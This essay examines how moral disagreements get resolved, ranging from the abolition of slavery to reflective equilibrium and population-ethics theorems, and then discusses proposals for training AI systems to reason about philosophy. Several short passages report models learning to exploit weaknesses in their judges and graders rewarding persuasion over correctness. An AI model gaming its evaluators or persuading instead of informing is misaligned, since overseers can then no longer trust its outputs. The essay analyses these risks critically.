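Slavery is the best example of people coming to agree about a moral question. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, in answer to critics who thought all slavery was unjust. For most of the next 2,000 years, nearly every large society allowed slavery. The British parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire in 1833, Brazil abolished it in 1888, and Mauritania became the last country to do so in 1981. Millions of people still live in conditions close to slavery, but no government now says this is right.

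This agreement weakens Mackie's first premise, since it shows that people can stop disagreeing about a moral question. But it doesn't prove that slavery is wrong. If agreement made a moral view true, slavery would have been acceptable in the centuries when almost everybody with power accepted it. People can also come to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Union armies ended slavery in the American South, and the British navy pressured other countries to give up the slave trade. If the slave states had won the war, more people today might believe that slavery is acceptable.

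So we need to know how people came to agree. The Rembrandt experts' agreement was better evidence because each had first judged the portraits alone. Opponents of slavery were less independent, but they came to oppose it for different reasons. Quakers objected on religious grounds, some Enlightenment writers appealed to natural rights, and in 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that ended slavery there without waiting for either group. Many British readers also learned what slavery was like from Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who published his life story in 1789. It is a good sign when people change their minds after learning more about the victims, and a better one when the change requires a sacrifice. In 1833 British taxpayers took on a debt of up to £20 million to free the slaves, although the money went to the slave owners.

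A realist will say that these people were discovering something that had always been true. An expressivist can say that people have similar capacities for sympathy, and that their attitudes became more alike as they learned more about slaves' lives and lost their excuses for ignoring them. Both can explain the change and call it an improvement. Agreement about slavery therefore does little to decide between realism and expressivism, but it shows that evidence and argument can help change people's minds about a moral question, even when a great deal of money depends on the answer.

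## Can answers that cannot be checked directly be checked indirectly?

People can't measure wrongness directly, but they can test the factual claims in a moral argument and whether somebody's moral beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, many defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were content. Equiano's British readers learned from his book that this was false, and they could learn it without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. A few writers think AI systems could greatly extend this kind of checking.

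### Factual claims inside moral arguments

The researcher Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI, said in a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that disputes that seem to be purely about values usually contain claims about how the world works. For example, some people once defended barring women from professions by saying that women didn't want to enter them. Shulman calls this absurd, because if it were true, nobody would have needed the ban.

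Other arguments of this kind take more work to check. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor who had taught at Harvard, warned that studying as men did would ruin women's health. His argument was roughly this:

1. Studying as men do makes women ill.
2. Women ought not to do what makes them ill.
3. So women ought not to study as men do.

The first premise of Clarke's argument is a medical claim, though the second is value-laden. In 1885 an association of women graduates published a survey of 705 of them and found no sign that college had harmed their health. The association had an interest in the result, and graduates who were ill may have been less likely to reply, but anyone who doubted the survey could run another. If the first premise is false, the argument fails even for people who accept the second.

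Clarke's conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Someone who gives up his argument may say that a woman's duty is to her home, and no survey of graduates' health bears on that. But few opponents of women's education said only that. Shulman says people who opposed rights for women always made false claims about what would happen if women got them. He was less willing to name a present-day controversy that AI might settle, because any example would offend part of the audience.

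An argument can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Shulman describes journalists who stir up hatred of a group by reporting one offence after another by its members. The reports may all be accurate, even though the group's members commit such offences no more often than anyone else. To check whether such a newspaper misleads people, we could ask its readers how common these offences are and compare their answers with the statistics. If readers overestimated the rate, the editor could no longer defend the reports as informative, though the result wouldn't show what he ought to print.

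### Reflective equilibrium

People who agree about the facts can still check whether their moral beliefs fit together. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how we justify rules of logic and of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. We give up a rule if it leads to inferences we can't accept, and an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied this method to ethics and called its goal reflective equilibrium. You start with your considered judgments, the ones you make calmly and with nothing to gain. You look for principles that would explain them, and where the two conflict, you revise whichever you find less credible.

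We can try this on a 1972 example from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning.

1. You judge that you ought to wade in, although it will ruin your £200 coat.
2. You suggest a principle that explains this: if you can save a life at a small cost to yourself, you ought to do it.
3. You notice that if £200 would save a child abroad, the principle requires you to send it. You had thought that such gifts were generous but optional, so you have to change either the principle or that judgment.
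4. You try limiting the principle to people nearby. But if you could save a distant child by pressing a button that destroyed your coat, it would still seem wrong not to press it. You drop the limit and accept that it is wrong to give nothing.
5. You then notice that after giving £200 you could give another £200, and so on until you had very little left. You can't believe that you have to do this, so you change the principle to take account of how much you have already given.

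You have revised both a judgment and a principle. Other people might stop revising at a different point. Singer, for example, was willing to accept a conclusion almost as demanding as the one you rejected in step 5.

Initial mistakes can survive this process. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine a person whose considered judgments include the belief that people should occasionally kill at random. If he holds this belief firmly enough, he can reach equilibrium by adjusting his other beliefs to fit it, and still be wrong.

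Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had raised a similar objection to Goodman in 1980, using gamblers. After ten blacks in a row at roulette, many people think that red is due. On reflection, some accept a general rule that luck evens out, which fits their judgments perfectly. But on a European wheel, which has 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green, the probability of red is still 18/37. Gamblers can discover this by recording what follows each run of blacks, whereas someone who believes in random killing has no comparable observations to record.

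Rawls answered that we should also consider rival theories and the arguments for them, and later philosophers added facts about where our judgments come from. Such facts can show that a judgment is unreliable even when nobody knows the right answer. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers several moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as it affected other people's. The order can't affect what is right, so if these puzzles have right answers, some of the philosophers got them wrong. Shulman similarly recommends asking, on political questions, whether you would reason the same way if the parties had swapped sides. Tests like these catch people whose judgments change for irrelevant reasons, but not people who make the same mistake every time.

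### Impossibility theorems

Sometimes we can prove that a set of moral beliefs is inconsistent. An impossibility theorem shows that no view can meet every condition on a list. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has several such theorems. Here is a short proof that developed out of Parfit's work. The numbers in it measure how well each person's life goes, and any life above zero is worth living.

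- Outcome A has 1,000 people at 100.
- Outcome B has the same 1,000 people at 101, and 99,000 others at 1.
- Outcome C has the 100,000 people from B, all at 3.

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people have equal welfare and a higher total, 300,000 units instead of 200,000. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. But everyone in C has a life barely worth living. With bigger numbers, the same reasoning would favour a vast population of people with such lives over billions of people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

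Anyone can check the proof in a few minutes. It shows that we can't accept both comparisons, reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and also hold that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published a theorem that is harder to reject because its conditions are weaker. He proved that any theory that ranks populations by their welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unattractive consequences. One is the Repugnant Conclusion. Another is the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with terrible lives than to add people with good ones.

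The theorem doesn't show which belief to give up. People who rank outcomes by average welfare deny that B is better than A, since the average falls from 100 to 2. But their view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If we add one person in torment, at −100, to outcome A, the average falls to about 99.8. If we instead add 1,000 people with excellent lives, at 90, it falls to 95. On this view it is better to add the person in torment, which hardly anyone can believe. People who rank outcomes by total welfare accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead. Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, has argued that "better than" may not be transitive.

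Proofs of this kind have still helped people reach some agreement. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory should not be rejected just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. One of their reasons was that, according to the theorems, a theory can avoid the conclusion only by giving up some other plausible principle. The signatories continue to disagree about which theory is right.

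An AI system could search for more theorems like this, and people could check the proofs. But judging whether a theorem is worth having is harder. One blogger asked the language model Claude for new impossibility proofs and got three. He found the first somewhat interesting, the second uninteresting, and the third a trivial case of a result that the economist Amartya Sen had published in 1970. A reader then pointed out that the first proof included an axiom it never used.

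### Choosing rules of reasoning by their record

Shulman also has a proposal for questions that remain after all this, including philosophical ones. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Write down some rules of reasoning in ordinary language. One might be to state your hypothesis before you look at the data.
2. Train AI systems to follow different sets of these rules.
3. Test the systems on questions whose answers people know but the systems don't. For example, a system trained only on text from before 2022 can try to predict the events of 2022.
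4. Choose the set of rules with the best record, keeping it as short and simple as possible.
5. Apply those rules to questions whose answers nobody can check.

He thinks good rules can make a great difference. For example, he says results hold up much better when a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows what it will find. He admits that step 3 is difficult for large questions, because there has been only one history. If trainers correct a system's forecast of the 2008 recession, they also give it hints about unemployment in 2009, so its next forecast isn't a fresh test.

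In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI systems to reason well about philosophy. In the essay's version, developers build several systems that are far more intelligent than people and that differ, for example, in how much weight they put on intuitions or simplicity. The developers find out which system does best in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask it about ethics.

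The essay concedes that a way of reasoning that is right for checkable questions may be wrong for others. Suppose a system that gives great weight to simplicity does better at physics than one that trusts intuitions about particular cases. Asked about the footbridge case, the first system answers that we should push the man, because the theory that we should always save the most lives is simple. The second answers that we shouldn't. The first system's record in physics supports its answer only if the truth about ethics is as simple as the laws of physics, and doing well at physics is no evidence of that.

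A good record is also compatible with very strange rules. Someone could follow the methods of science on every question that people can check and the teachings of his sect on all the others, and he would never fail a test. Shulman expects some people to want AI products that reason one way about whether a program will run and another way about religion or politics. Shulman's preference for short, simple rules counts against such products. But the sect member, like many philosophers who belong to no sect, can reply that ethics is a different kind of subject.

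In the comments on Forethought's site, a reader suggested that we think about how the two kinds of question differ and adjust for the differences. Someone replied that we could also test the systems on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. The reader thought this was an improvement, but also wanted to ask whether the systems' rules seem plausible in themselves. These additions are sensible, but they bring us back to reflective equilibrium, since we would be choosing rules partly because they agree with our own judgments, which may be wrong. Shulman's plan adds to this a way to discard rules that do badly where we can test them.

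### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they agree with the philosophers. Developers use the grades to improve the systems. If philosophers can recognise work that is better than their own, the systems will eventually surpass them. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

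The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. The essay points out that it is easier to see that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. A reader replied that it is "not at all obvious" that this holds in general. Checking the factors of a large number by multiplying them is much easier than finding them, but confirming that a chess move is the best one available generally takes as much work as finding it.

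The example of Parfit also conflates recognising philosophical skill with recognising correct conclusions. Many philosophers admire his arguments but think his conclusions are false, so they can recognise his skill without being able to tell whether he is right. The essay allows that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. If so, the ladder could produce a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian, with no grounds for choosing between them.

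Mistakes could also build up. If each generation had a 10% chance of introducing a serious error that later ones couldn't detect, the chance of getting through ten generations without one would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The essay suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers on which they agree. This would catch errors that occur in only one ladder. But systems trained on much the same books may share the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence, just as the art experts' agreement would be if they had conferred before judging the portraits.

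Another danger is that graders will reward whatever convinces them. If philosophers reward the essays that persuade them, they may end up with systems that are very good at persuading philosophers, whether or not the essays are right. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. Good debaters can argue for either side of a motion, so when one of them wins, we learn little about whether the motion is true, and the same goes for a system that argues even better.

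Despite these problems, the essay gives a personal estimate of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, without predicting when. One reason is that people already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after their light can no longer reach us. Evolution gave us this ability as a by-product of selecting for survival and reproduction, so developers who aim for it directly might do better.

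A commenter objected that we know about the stars from physics, which rests on a great deal of observation, and that moral knowledge also comes from experience of the world. This is a fair criticism of the essay's claim that philosophy can advance quickly because it needs no experiments. For example, nobody could have worked out the findings of the survey of women graduates by reasoning alone. But people disagree about whether ethics has anything like the physical laws that let us learn about the stars.

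The essay also considers whether a system that can't feel pain could understand why pain is bad. It answers that systems learn many human judgments from human writing, and that if consciousness turned out to be necessary, we should build conscious systems to do the work. Learning from human writing helps only if the judgments in it are right, and building conscious systems would raise a new moral question about how to treat them.

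### Conceptual research

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some researchers only have to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with experiments or mathematics. People can't test conceptual research with experiments or formal methods when they need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

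On this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, although it changed people's concepts of space and time, because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast about the year 2100 is conceptual research now but won't be in 2100, when people can check it. Carlsmith thinks people have a weaker record of judging conceptual research than of judging science. But he is worried about AI, and some of the research needed to make it safe is conceptual, so he wants AI systems that can do such research well.

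One reader objected that ordinary science is full of conceptual work too. He wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals after releasing them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the measurements would only have produced the same two figures. He concluded that the scientists who gave the shorter figure had actually measured how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between the cells.

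Carlsmith replied that his definition concerns how we evaluate an idea, not what kind of thinking produced it. Once somebody has suggested that the chemicals drift away, biologists can test the suggestion. The reader had a good answer, which was that we can usually confirm an omission that an AI system points out in a paper, but we can't confirm its claim that nothing is missing. Moral arguments have the same problem, because people who read the case for eating meat can check each objection they are shown but can't check that there isn't a better one.

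Carlsmith suggests ways to test how good the judges are. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, choose people who fail to spot them, and see whether those people do better with help from AI systems. They could also train a system on easy problems and test it on slightly harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard to mark. Both tests need questions on which philosophers agree, and Carlsmith thinks there are enough narrow ones, such as whether an objection is forceful. Someone who passed these tests would have shown that they can find a bad step in an argument, but they might still start from the wrong premises.

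### Answer keys and rubrics

AI developers face the same difference when they train their systems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train its model R1 to reason. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the correct ones and ran its code against a set of tests, so nobody had to mark the reasoning. During this training, an early version's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network as the judge, because models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

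Results on FrontierMath Tier 4 show how much AI systems have improved on questions whose answers people can check. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched this set of research-level mathematics problems in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. An answer key can therefore contain many errors, but mathematicians were able to find these and correct most or all of them.

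For questions without an answer key, developers often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions this way, with another language model awarding the points. These models did better than models trained with a single overall mark for each answer. We could write a rubric for the question about factory farming, with points for discussing what pigs feel and for considering whether one shopper makes a difference. But we couldn't give a point for the right verdict unless we already knew what it was.

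MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem by grading a model's moral reasoning and not its verdict. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas and more than 23,000 grading criteria, written with the help of experts in moral philosophy. For example, a model gets credit for noticing who might be harmed. The test can show that a model considers what philosophers think it should, but two models could both get full marks and recommend opposite things.

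Other studies have asked ordinary people to rate the answers. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) showed Americans moral advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct. The ratings measure which advice people liked. If the readers shared a moral mistake, they would have given higher ratings to advice that made the same mistake.

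Nobody has a score for philosophy to compare with the 97.6%, but that doesn't mean AI systems are bad at it. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current systems above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, and Carlsmith held a similar view in 2025. These are impressions, though, and a philosopher who had tried using language models for formal work in ethics reported that they were surprisingly bad at it.

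### Will AI philosophy keep up?

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai expects AI to lag behind in philosophy. He compares this to the trouble image generators used to have with hands, which often came out with four or six fingers. The training data had too few good pictures of hands, and it also has too little good philosophy, mixed in with a great deal of bad. Developers can take more photographs of hands, and anyone can see when a hand has six fingers. Dai points out that nobody can produce good philosophy to order or easily tell whether a system is getting better at it. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as he expected.

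Some readers were less worried. One said that people won't give power to systems they know to be incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. That is reassuring about incompetence people can see, but Dai is concerned about systems whose philosophy sounds good. In the discussion of his earlier post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he says we need AI systems that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Another reader there thought AI might narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so have more room to improve. Dai replied that companies will spend more on technical ability, since that is what customers pay for.

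*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explains that Williamson, a British philosopher, thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and is much less unusual than most people suppose. Mathematics isn't a natural science either. If Williamson is right, whatever makes AI systems good at other sciences may also make them good at philosophy. Dai answers that people can state explicitly how mathematics works, by giving axioms and rules of proof, but nobody can do this for philosophy.

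A little evidence supports Dai's view. Chiu and colleagues found that models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their scores on MoReBench. But they tested models from 2025, and their rubric measures only part of what makes someone good at ethics. To find out whether a newer system was better at reaching the right verdicts, we would need moral questions that were hard enough to be a useful test but whose answers we were sure of.
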